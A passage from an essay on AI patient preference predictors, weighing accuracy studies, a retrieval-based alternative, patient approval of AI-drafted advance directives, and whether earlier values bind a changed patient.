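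It is reasonable to divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, because a model can't be expected to match people every time if they change their answers within two weeks. But nobody has divided the surrogates' 68% in this way. If the patients in those studies had also agreed with themselves 81.25% of the time, the surrogates' normalised accuracy would have been 84%, almost the same as the model's. The same division would raise the score for tossing a coin on yes-or-no questions from 50% to 62%. The surrogates' 68% should therefore be compared with the model's undivided accuracy of 69%.

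These two figures aren't perfectly comparable either. The survey questions had 3.7 possible answers on average, while questions about accepting or refusing a treatment usually have two. Random guessing would be right only 27% of the time on the survey, so the model's task was harder in that respect. But the survey covered subjects such as public policy, religion and gender roles, and nobody knows how well the result carries over to decisions about feeding tubes.

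The interviews raised the model's accuracy by about 11 percentage points before normalisation. When the model knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology, its normalised accuracy was 0.71, or about 58% before normalisation. Randomly removing 80% of the interview transcript reduced normalised accuracy only from 0.85 to 0.79.

In a 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers repeated the test on the same participants with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They also removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. Given only the interview, the new model was right 69.4% of the time, so two years of progress in language models had hardly changed the result. Adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

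The revision also gives a rough idea of where the correct answers came from. For 200 participants, the researchers had the model label whether the interview contained the answer to each survey question. The interview stated the answer for about 10% of questions, gave some basis for inferring it for about 40%, and gave no basis for the other half. Even if the model got every question in the first two groups right, they would account for only 50 of its 69 points. At least 19 points, more than a quarter of its correct answers, must have come from questions in the last group. The labels are approximate, but many of the correct answers must have come from general knowledge about people, or from luck.

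Marchegiani objects that the study provides little evidence about the personalised predictor because its model had the interview in its prompt, whereas Earp and colleagues propose fine-tuning. The revised study includes a fine-tuned model, which predicted personality traits about as well as the prompted one. But that model was trained on many participants at once, so the result doesn't show how well a model trained on one person's text would do.

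The results were worst when participants played games for real money, such as one in which they decided how much to share with a stranger. No version of the prompted model predicted their choices clearly better than assuming that everyone would do what the average participant did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and what values they express, but not how those values affect their behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

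If that is right, a model could describe someone's values well and still fail to predict their choices. A predictor that set aside irrational fears, as Earp and colleagues want, would sometimes do so by design. It would favour a drip for the man with the needle phobia, which would count as an error in a test based on what he said he would choose.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

In Marchegiani's example of the takeaway orders and horror films, the model predicted correctly without any evidence of what the patient valued. An accuracy test can't distinguish such a prediction from one based on her values.

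A correct prediction that S would refuse tube feeding gets the same accuracy score whatever it was based on. It could have come from the base rate of refusal, from a tendency of the base model that had nothing to do with her, or from her emails. If it came from her emails, the model might have picked up a value she held, a fear she was ashamed of, or the music she liked.

Accuracy can still be evidence about values if the tests cover enough different decisions. A model built on the assumption that S valued independence might predict that she would turn down a loan, accept a stairlift, refuse a live-in carer and choose a risky operation over a safe one that would leave her in a wheelchair. If all these predictions were correct, and most people like her would have decided differently, we could reasonably conclude that she held something like that value. One correct prediction about CPR would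 not support that conclusion, because people want CPR for many reasons. No number of correct predictions could show that she endorsed the value, because she would have made the same choices even if she wished she cared less about independence.

### Why nobody can check the answer for S

All these tests use people who can answer, so they don't check predictions for people who can't. Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) note in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that, 18 years after the first proposal, no hospital had adopted a predictor in real care. Earp and colleagues explain why hospital use wouldn't provide that check either.

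S may have left no record of what she wanted, and she can't be asked now. If her doctors stop tube feeding, she will die, and nobody will find out whether she would have agreed. Even her recovery might not settle the question. If she woke up and said she was glad they had continued, she would be speaking as a survivor, and she might have said the opposite before her collapse. An illness can change a person so much that her later opinion is poor evidence of her earlier one.

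Nobody can check her husband's or her parents' answers either. Earp and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best available substitutes for a direct check and compare all the methods on the same terms. Besides the usual imagined scenarios, they suggest studying people who are about to lose the ability to decide. Researchers could record a patient's preferences shortly before the loss, give the model only earlier material, and ask the patient again if she recovered.

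That would be an improvement, because a patient who is about to have a dangerous brain operation has probably thought harder about her answer than a volunteer filling in a form. But the people tested would still differ from the people who need the predictor. The participants in Park's study had talked about themselves for two hours. Someone like S, who collapsed without warning at 26, may have left much less data, so a model could be much less accurate for her than it was in the test.

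### Tests that would say more about ownership

Researchers could learn more about ownership from volunteers if they measured more than overall accuracy. The simplest change would be to report separate results for people whose answers are unusual for their group, such as the 8% of the older Swiss adults who would not forgo treatment. A model that is right about these people can't be relying on the base rate. A study would need a large sample to include enough of them, but a personalised predictor would matter most for them.

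A second test would give the model a similar stranger's interview instead of the volunteer's own. Researchers would match each volunteer with someone of the same age, sex, education and religion, then see how well the model still predicted the volunteer's answers. A random stranger's text can show whether the model reacts to any personal writing, but the match is important because a volunteer's interview also reveals what group she belongs to. If the model has learned only that she is a churchgoing nurse from a small town, it should predict her answers just as well from another such nurse's interview.

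With invented numbers, for volunteers who gave the usual answer for their group on 70% of questions, the results might be:

| Interview the model receives | Right when the volunteer's answer is usual | Right when it is unusual | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 5% | 70% |
| A similar stranger's | 95% | 15% | 71% |
| The volunteer's own | 93% | 40% | 77% |

Overall, the model predicts the volunteer's answers only 6 points better from her own interview than from the stranger's. On her unusual answers the gap is 25 points, which is good evidence that its predictions reflect her in particular. But using her own interview makes the model slightly worse at predicting her usual answers.

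Park and colleagues made a similar comparison in their revision. They checked each simulation's answers against the real person's and against those of a generic simulation made without personal information. When the model received only someone's demographic details, its answers matched the generic simulation's 75% of the time and the person's 61% of the time. When it received the interview and survey answers, its answers matched the generic simulation's 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. The richer data therefore made the answers more individual, but those answers matched the person's only 3.6 percentage points more often than they matched a prediction based on the person's demographic details and political party alone.

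Even a large gap between the two interviews wouldn't show that the model had found one of the volunteer's values, since some other detail specific to her could cause the gap.

To find out whether a person accepts the values behind a prediction, researchers would have to have the model list the values it relied on, then ask her whether they are hers and whether she would want them to guide her treatment. But people readily accept general descriptions of themselves. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave all his students the same personality description, which each believed was written individually, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. Almost anyone would probably accept "You value your independence but care deeply about your family." A fair test would therefore show each volunteer two descriptions, her own and a similar stranger's, without telling her which was which.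 If volunteers accepted both equally often, their acceptance would be very weak evidence that the predicted values were their own.

People's answers might also change during the test. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained a prototype AI agent to make decisions for them in future care. They could change their stated preferences between five scenarios, and nine did so at least once. After the fourth scenario, one participant lowered two ratings from 5 to 1, for trade-offs involving pain and cost, and explained that CPR would be a burdensome way of prolonging life. Lifestyle preferences stayed the same, while those about the goals of care and these trade-offs varied more.

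The study is too small to show how common such changes are. They could mean that people were working out what they had valued all along, or just reacting to the latest scenario. Asking them again a few weeks later would help show which. But if a person's answer depends on which scenario she has just read, she may not yet have a settled view, so failing to find one is not a flaw in the model.

The most useful volunteers might be those who accepted a prediction but rejected the reason for it. Someone might say, "Yes, that's what I would choose, but only because I can never say no to my mother." An accuracy test would count this answer as a success, even though, for the S who always gave in to her parents, it would have been the only answer showing that the model was relying on a value she didn't accept.

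## Showing the person's own words, or having the person approve predictions in advance

S can't look at a prediction and reject the reason behind it, as a volunteer can, so her family would have to trust the model's description of her values. They could avoid this by using a computer only to find what she wrote, then reading it themselves. Or, if someone had shown S the predictions before her collapse, she could have corrected them.

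### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani argues for searching a patient's records instead of predicting from them. In this account, the personalised predictor has two aims. Its output should be accurate, meaning as close as possible to what the patient would have chosen, and justified, meaning based on evidence from the patient's own records rather than on what similar people want. Someone who thinks a correct prediction is enough could drop the second aim.

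If a patient's records contain evidence of what she wanted, her relatives and doctors can read it, and the predictor is unnecessary. Marchegiani thinks the predictor is also worse than reading, because fine-tuning on a chat message discards information about who received it, when she sent it and whether she was joking. If the records contain no such evidence, the model still gives an answer, using patterns from other people's text. That doesn't help anyone who wanted a decision based on her own values. It can also mislead, because an answer from a model trained on her emails looks personal even when it comes from other people's text, whereas everyone knows that a population predictor's answer comes from other people.

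Marchegiani works through the case of Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed for the rest of her life. She left no directive. The case has three versions:

| What Alice's records contain | What the predictor reports | Marchegiani's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A month before the crash, she told a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and on a machine | She would refuse life support | Correct, but the message shows this too, and also that it was recent, private and part of a long, thoughtful conversation |
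| Nothing about illness, death, religion or related values | She wants life support | Nothing she wrote supports this, but her family can't tell |
| Years of statements that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, as her church taught, and some recent doubts | She wants life support | The more frequent view has drowned out the more recent one |

Marchegiani considers the last version the most realistic. Alice told only one friend about her doubts and kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. Earp and colleagues had suggested training for more epochs on the most important sources, but this wouldn't help here, because Alice expressed both views in private conversations with people close to her. Marchegiani also asks why developers who already know which passages are important shouldn't just show those passages to the family.

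### How the retrieval tool would work

Marchegiani calls the alternative a Patient Preference Retriever. It would work roughly like this:

1. Developers collect Alice's emails, messages, posts and records, split them into short passages, and label each with its date and source.
2. Software converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
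3. A clinician enters a question, such as whether Alice would want doctors to keep her alive with severe brain damage.
4. A language model turns the question into two opposite statements, one in which the speaker wants this and one in which she doesn't.
5. Software converts both statements into vectors and finds the passages closest to each.
6. A language model arranges these passages in two groups, word for word, with their dates and links to the originals.

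A common measure of how close two vectors **a** and **b** are is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

In a simplified example with two numbers per vector, the first might measure how much a passage is about medical machines and the second how much it is about family. If the clinician's statement is (3, 1), a passage at (6, 2) points in the same direction and scores 1, while a passage at (1, 3) scores 0.6. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have a meaning anyone could name. The search compares meanings, so it could find a remark about Gran's ventilator even if Alice never used the words "life support".

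In Marchegiani's sample output, the evidence that Alice might refuse includes an email to her sister about not wanting to live "hooked up to machines", a message about her fear of ending up in a coma, and her registration as an organ donor. The evidence that she might accept includes a message about not wanting to leave her children, a Facebook comment against "pulling the plug if there's still hope", and an email telling a new colleague, "My faith is a big part of who I am." Alice's relatives and doctors would then decide together how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

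### Weak clues that add up

Marchegiani treats evidence as either present or absent, but it comes in degrees. Suppose that 20% of women like S would want tube feeding, and that her messages contain six remarks that bear on the question only slightly, such as the one about her uncle's doctors. Suppose also that each remark is twice as likely to come from a woman who would want the tube as from one who wouldn't. If the remarks are independent of each other, each one doubles the odds:

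| Remarks taken into account | Odds that S would want tube feeding | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 to 4 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 to 4 | 67% |
| 6 | 64 to 4 | 94% |

Any one of these remarks alone would leave her family expecting her to refuse, but all six together make it very likely that she would accept. With only a list of passages, her family would have to combine the remarks themselves, and they could do that only if the search had found all six. So a predictor could be useful even when the records contain no statement worth quoting.

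This is a real gap in the dilemma, but a narrower one than the table suggests. If S made all six remarks in the week after her uncle's funeral, they may amount to little more than one clue, and the chance should stay nearer 33%. The factor of two also has to come from knowledge of other people, so the prediction would depend on both S's own words and population patterns. A developer could also show the family the six remarks along with the prediction. If a model can't identify any passages that change its answer, the family should treat the answer as one about women like S.

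Marchegiani accepts that a predictor might be accurate even without direct evidence, but wants developers to compare it with the retriever as well as with surrogates. Marchegiani thinks the predictor would probably need to be much more accurate to make up for being harder to check. Researchers could run this comparison by giving some surrogates the passages, others the prediction and others both, then seeing whose answers best matched a volunteer's own.

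The charge that a predictor is *unhelpful* without personal evidence also assumes that the aim is justification. A family with no other guidance might be glad to know what most women like S would want. The charge that it is *misleading* applies even if the aim is only accuracy, because people still need to know where an answer came from, but honest labelling would deal with this. Developers could also reduce the loss of context by including each message's date and recipient in the training text, although relatives still couldn't see how the model had used them.

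### Choosing and sorting passages

The retriever shows people's exact words, but it still relies on inference. Alice's organ donor registration appears as evidence that she might refuse life support, but many people register because they want to help others after they die, and would still want every treatment while they live. Her remark about her faith appears as evidence that she might accept. That makes sense if she still believed what her church taught about life support. In the version of the case where she had begun to doubt that teaching, her old email to a colleague would be listed as evidence for the wrong choice.

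Opposite statements can also have very similar vectors, because they share a subject and most of their words. "I would never want a feeding tube" could therefore turn up near both of the clinician's statements, and a language model would have to decide which one it belonged with. Other important passages may not turn up at all. If Alice had expressed her doubts as "I don't know if I believe any of it any more", they would be close to statements about religion and far from statements about brain damage.

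The number of passages shown matters too. Suppose Alice defended her church's teaching in 60 messages and questioned it in 4, and the tool shows the four closest passages on each side. Searching separately for each side keeps her doubts from being lost among the more numerous defenses, which is a clear advantage over fine-tuning. But her family would see four passages on each side and might think she had been evenly divided all along.

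Retrieval lets Alice's relatives check the evidence it shows them, which nobody can do with the weights of a fine-tuned model. Her sister could point out that organ donation has nothing to do with the question, and open the original conversation to see whether Alice was joking. But she can't object to the omission of a message she has never seen, so the evidence may still be incomplete.

Retrieval is also better than prediction for finding out what someone endorsed, because people often say what they think of their own desires. The S who gave in to her parents told a friend in a message that she was sick of living like this. But a question about tube feeding probably wouldn't bring up that message. Someone would have to ask whether she resented pleasing her parents, and her husband is much more likely than her parents to think of asking that.

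If the search found it, her parents might read it at her bedside. Marchegiani acknowledges that the retriever is worse for privacy than the predictor, since it could reveal a patient's affair or a friend's secrets in the original words. Earp and colleagues suggest running predictors on local computers so that personal data stay in the hospital, but this wouldn't keep S's messages from her family. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first, but that person would then be deciding what the family needed to know.

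### Letting the person correct the predictions

S could have settled many of these questions herself at 25. According to Earp and colleagues, Ballantyne and Style proposed that a personalised predictor could draft an advance directive for someone who can still make decisions. The person would then approve or edit the draft, perhaps with her family.

Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, both intensive care specialists, suggest a similar document, the P4-assisted living will, in *Beyond presumed autonomy* (2025). They were responding to Annoni's objection that the predictor doesn't respect autonomy. A person would formally consent to the predictor while she is competent, and later confirm that the living will fits her values as they change. They think giving a predictor full authority over a patient without such checks would probably be wrong, and call it "AI paternalism".

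Funer and Hempeler would rather use the technology to help people decide for themselves, because they rank a patient's own directive above any prediction. They think predictions could serve as prompts for a user to accept, change or just think about. One existing proposal is to tell the user what percentage of people like them would want CPR if the chance of leaving hospital alive was above 30%.

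They also describe digital tools that explain treatments in plainer language, simulate future illnesses, point out contradictions in a draft directive and store the result where doctors can find it. But they admit that many efforts to promote advance planning have had low uptake and produced little reflection. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin describes the blunter approach of giving people very strong incentives to complete a directive. That might get more directives signed, but if a predictor had already filled in the forms, it could also produce many directives that nobody had read.

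### What approval has to cover

Someone who approves a predictor could be approving its method, the values it ascribes to her, or its answer about a particular treatment.

| What S approves | What this would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The method: a predictor may use her emails and advise her doctors | Whether she would have objected to its use | Whether she held or endorsed the values it relies on |
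| A stated value: "I would rather die sooner than depend on others for everything" | Whether she accepts the value, at least as worded | What it implies for a particular treatment |
| A prediction: "I would refuse a feeding tube if I were permanently unaware" | What she wants in that situation | Why she wants it, and what she wants in other situations |

If S had approved the method in advance, that would answer Mainz's objection about people who hate the thought of software searching their messages, but it wouldn't make the predicted values hers. If she had appointed her husband to decide for her, doctors would have had good reason to follow him, but his values wouldn't have become hers. Her approval might also cover less than it seemed to. If the developers replaced the base model a year later and the new one gave a different answer from the same emails, it would be hard to say which answer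 she had authorised.

If S considers a particular prediction, such as that she would refuse a feeding tube, and approves it, the refusal becomes her own decision, and it no longer matters much that a model suggested it. But she can't approve an answer for each of the millions of possible medical situations. She may also agree with an answer for a different reason from the one behind the prediction. If her mother was sitting next to her when she ticked the box, her approval might reflect the value she wished she could be rid of.

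To make the value her own, she has to approve the value itself, knowing what it would lead to. A tool could state the value, show her several decisions that follow from it, including some she might dislike, and ask whether she still accepts it. For example, she might agree that she would rather die than depend on others, then learn that this would mean refusing treatment after a stroke if she would be left needing help to dress. If she still agreed, she would have endorsed a definite value. If she changed the wording to "depend on others without knowing who they are", she would have told her doctors far more than she could by ticking a box.

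The tool would also have to compare S's values with her choices. Bansback, Tan and colleagues asked patients aged 50 and over at 20 family practices to rate the importance of eight values from 1 to 10 and, separately, to choose among five options for life-sustaining treatment. If S gave "avoiding machines" a 10 and then asked for every treatment, the tool should show her the conflict instead of leaving its designers to decide which answer to believe.

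Careless approval could be worse than none. Suppose a predictor fills in 20 answers and gets 16 right, and S corrects three of the four mistakes before signing. The directive now has 19 correct answers, but she has also signed the remaining mistake, and doctors would rank that signed answer above her husband's memory of what she said. Without the signature, he could have persuaded them that the model was wrong.

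### When the tool shapes the answer

People who approve a draft may be influenced by what is already in it. Halpern and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care*. They randomly gave 132 seriously ill patients one of three versions of an advance directive. The share who chose comfort care was 77% when it was already ticked, 61% when nothing was ticked, and 43% when life-extending care was ticked. Patients could change any answer that was already ticked.

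A predictor's draft should fit the person better than a box ticked in advance for everyone, but it might also be harder to resist. Unlike a patient who disagrees with a standard form, S would be disagreeing with a draft presented as based on knowledge of her, possibly with her own past messages quoted as reasons.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, a study in which 15 people trained an AI agent, gives some evidence of this. Participants had to record their own decision about CPR before they saw the agent's recommendation and reasoning. The recommendation matched their decision in 56 of 75 cases, or 75%. In 9 of the other 19 cases, participants said they agreed with the agent after reading its reasoning. The study counts these 9 as agreement, so it reports a rate of 65 out of 75, or 86.7%. If participants had seen only a completed draft, nobody would have known that they had first decided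 differently in those 9 cases.

People who change their minds may be right to do so. *PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes a website with AI assistants that ask people about their values, answer questions about treatments and go through the consequences of each choice. Twelve people tried the website with and without the assistants. They wrote about 358 words on average with the assistants and 88 without, and rated the version with assistants as better for exploring their values. One participant refused every treatment after learning, while using the assistants, that CPR fails more often than it succeeds. They said they would probably have accepted every treatment without the assistants.

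For CPR, this looks like the correction of a false belief, and the participant's values may not have changed. But the failure rate of CPR is no reason to refuse a feeding tube. Unless the participant also learned something discouraging about the other treatments, that one striking fact may have influenced the whole directive.

Other participants found the assistants less helpful. One felt pressed to reply quickly and had less time to think, and another got stuck on the follow-up questions. A third lost confidence after realising how little they understood, though that may have been an accurate judgement. The study had only 12 participants, too few to tell how common these reactions are. Writing more words also doesn't prove that someone has understood herself better.

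Conversations with people also change what patients sign. Hsu and colleagues interviewed professionals in Taiwan who run planning consultations, and one remembered a patient who said nothing throughout and then chose every treatment. The patient's shocked relatives kept asking questions afterwards. The patient turned out to want to die with dignity, and soon signed a new directive. The relatives' questions may have helped the patient express an existing belief, or led the patient to give the answer the family expected, and the change of mind would look the same either way.

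A value can be S's own even if she took it from a parent, a priest or a novel. On Christman's account, whether it is hers depends on how she would react to learning where it came from. If S found out that the software described every young woman as valuing independence, she might reasonably withdraw her approval. Funer and Hempeler warn that AI tools can push people towards certain ways of stating their values, oversimplify difficult trade-offs and supply false information that users then believe.

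Designers could reduce the risk by asking for the person's own answer first, as the Singapore researchers did, and keeping a record of it. They could also show her the best case for the opposite answer, and ask again a few weeks later with no suggestion on the screen. If her answer changed with the presentation, she would learn that she had not yet made up her mind, and the directive should record this.

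### When preferences change

Even a carefully approved directive may go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only 70% of patients' preferences for care at the end of life were stable over time. If this held for a directive with 20 approved answers, about six would no longer match what the person wanted. Some preferences are more stable. Gomes and colleagues found in a review that, as their illness progressed, about 80% of patients did not change their minds about whether to die at home.

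Some changes in people's wishes are temporary. In *Context Changes Choices* (2006), Ditto and colleagues interviewed older adults before a hospital stay, soon after it and again some months later. The participants wanted less life-sustaining treatment just after their stay, but within months their wishes had almost returned to what they were before. A hospital might well ask patients to approve their directives in the week of discharge, when many would have temporarily different wishes.

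A preference can also change while the value behind it stays the same. A mother might want every treatment while her children are small and refuse most treatments once the children are grown, both times because she wants what is best for them. A value that a person has approved may therefore still be accurate after the answers they approved are out of date.

Earp and colleagues point out that a predictor has the advantage of being able to use data from the last few weeks, whereas a directive may be many years old. But the person won't have approved what the model infers from the new data. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya want the assisted living will to give doctors real-time guidance from people who endorsed its use in advance. But a patient who has lost capacity can no longer confirm that the latest guidance fits her values. Her doctors should know whether they are reading an answer she approved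 or an updated one she didn't.

### Whether earlier values bind a changed patient

The hardest cases involve patients who are still awake and seem to have become people with different wishes. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She enjoyed her days, painted much the same picture over and over, and liked holding a mystery novel although she no longer followed the story. Dworkin imagined that years earlier, when competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Should her doctors now let her die of an infection they could easily cure?

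Dworkin thought they should respect the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or avoiding pain, from critical interests, which depend on a person's convictions about what makes her life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, and antibiotics would serve them. But in Dworkin's view she also keeps the critical interests she formed earlier, and she can no longer reconsider them. Respecting her autonomy means respecting the judgement she made when she could still judge her life, even though she is happy now.

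The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that she doubted most people see their lives as stories whose endings must fit what came before. Many take life as it comes and change their minds about what they can bear. People who sign such a document also know little about what dementia will be like for them, and can't revise it once they find out. Dresser argued that the woman who now enjoys her paintings has interests of her own, and that her earlier self's fears are a poor reason to let her die.

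In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska challenged the assumption that Margo can no longer value anything. She argued that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still think things good, and not merely want them, even though they can no longer see their lives as a whole. If she is right, some patients have present values, as well as present pleasures, to weigh against their earlier values.

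A more accurate personalised predictor can't settle this dispute. Given Margo's old emails, it might correctly predict that the competent Margo would have refused antibiotics, but Dresser would still ask why that should decide the matter. Earp and colleagues say that carers should, where they can, ask incapacitated patients about their current attitudes, because those attitudes are clues to what the patients used to want and may deserve consideration in their own right.

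Approval matters here because Dworkin's argument is about a woman who made a decision. The argument is much weaker if Margo signed nothing and a model inferred from her emails that she would have hated such a life. Someone who accepts Dworkin's view could still refuse to let an inferred value outweigh her evident happiness.

Dresser's main objection has little force in S's case if her diagnosis is right, because she then has no experiences, and so no present pleasure or new wish that following her earlier values would override. Nobody asked S to examine and approve a statement of her values when she was 25. A value she had approved then would have given her husband and parents a firmer basis for deciding than any prediction.
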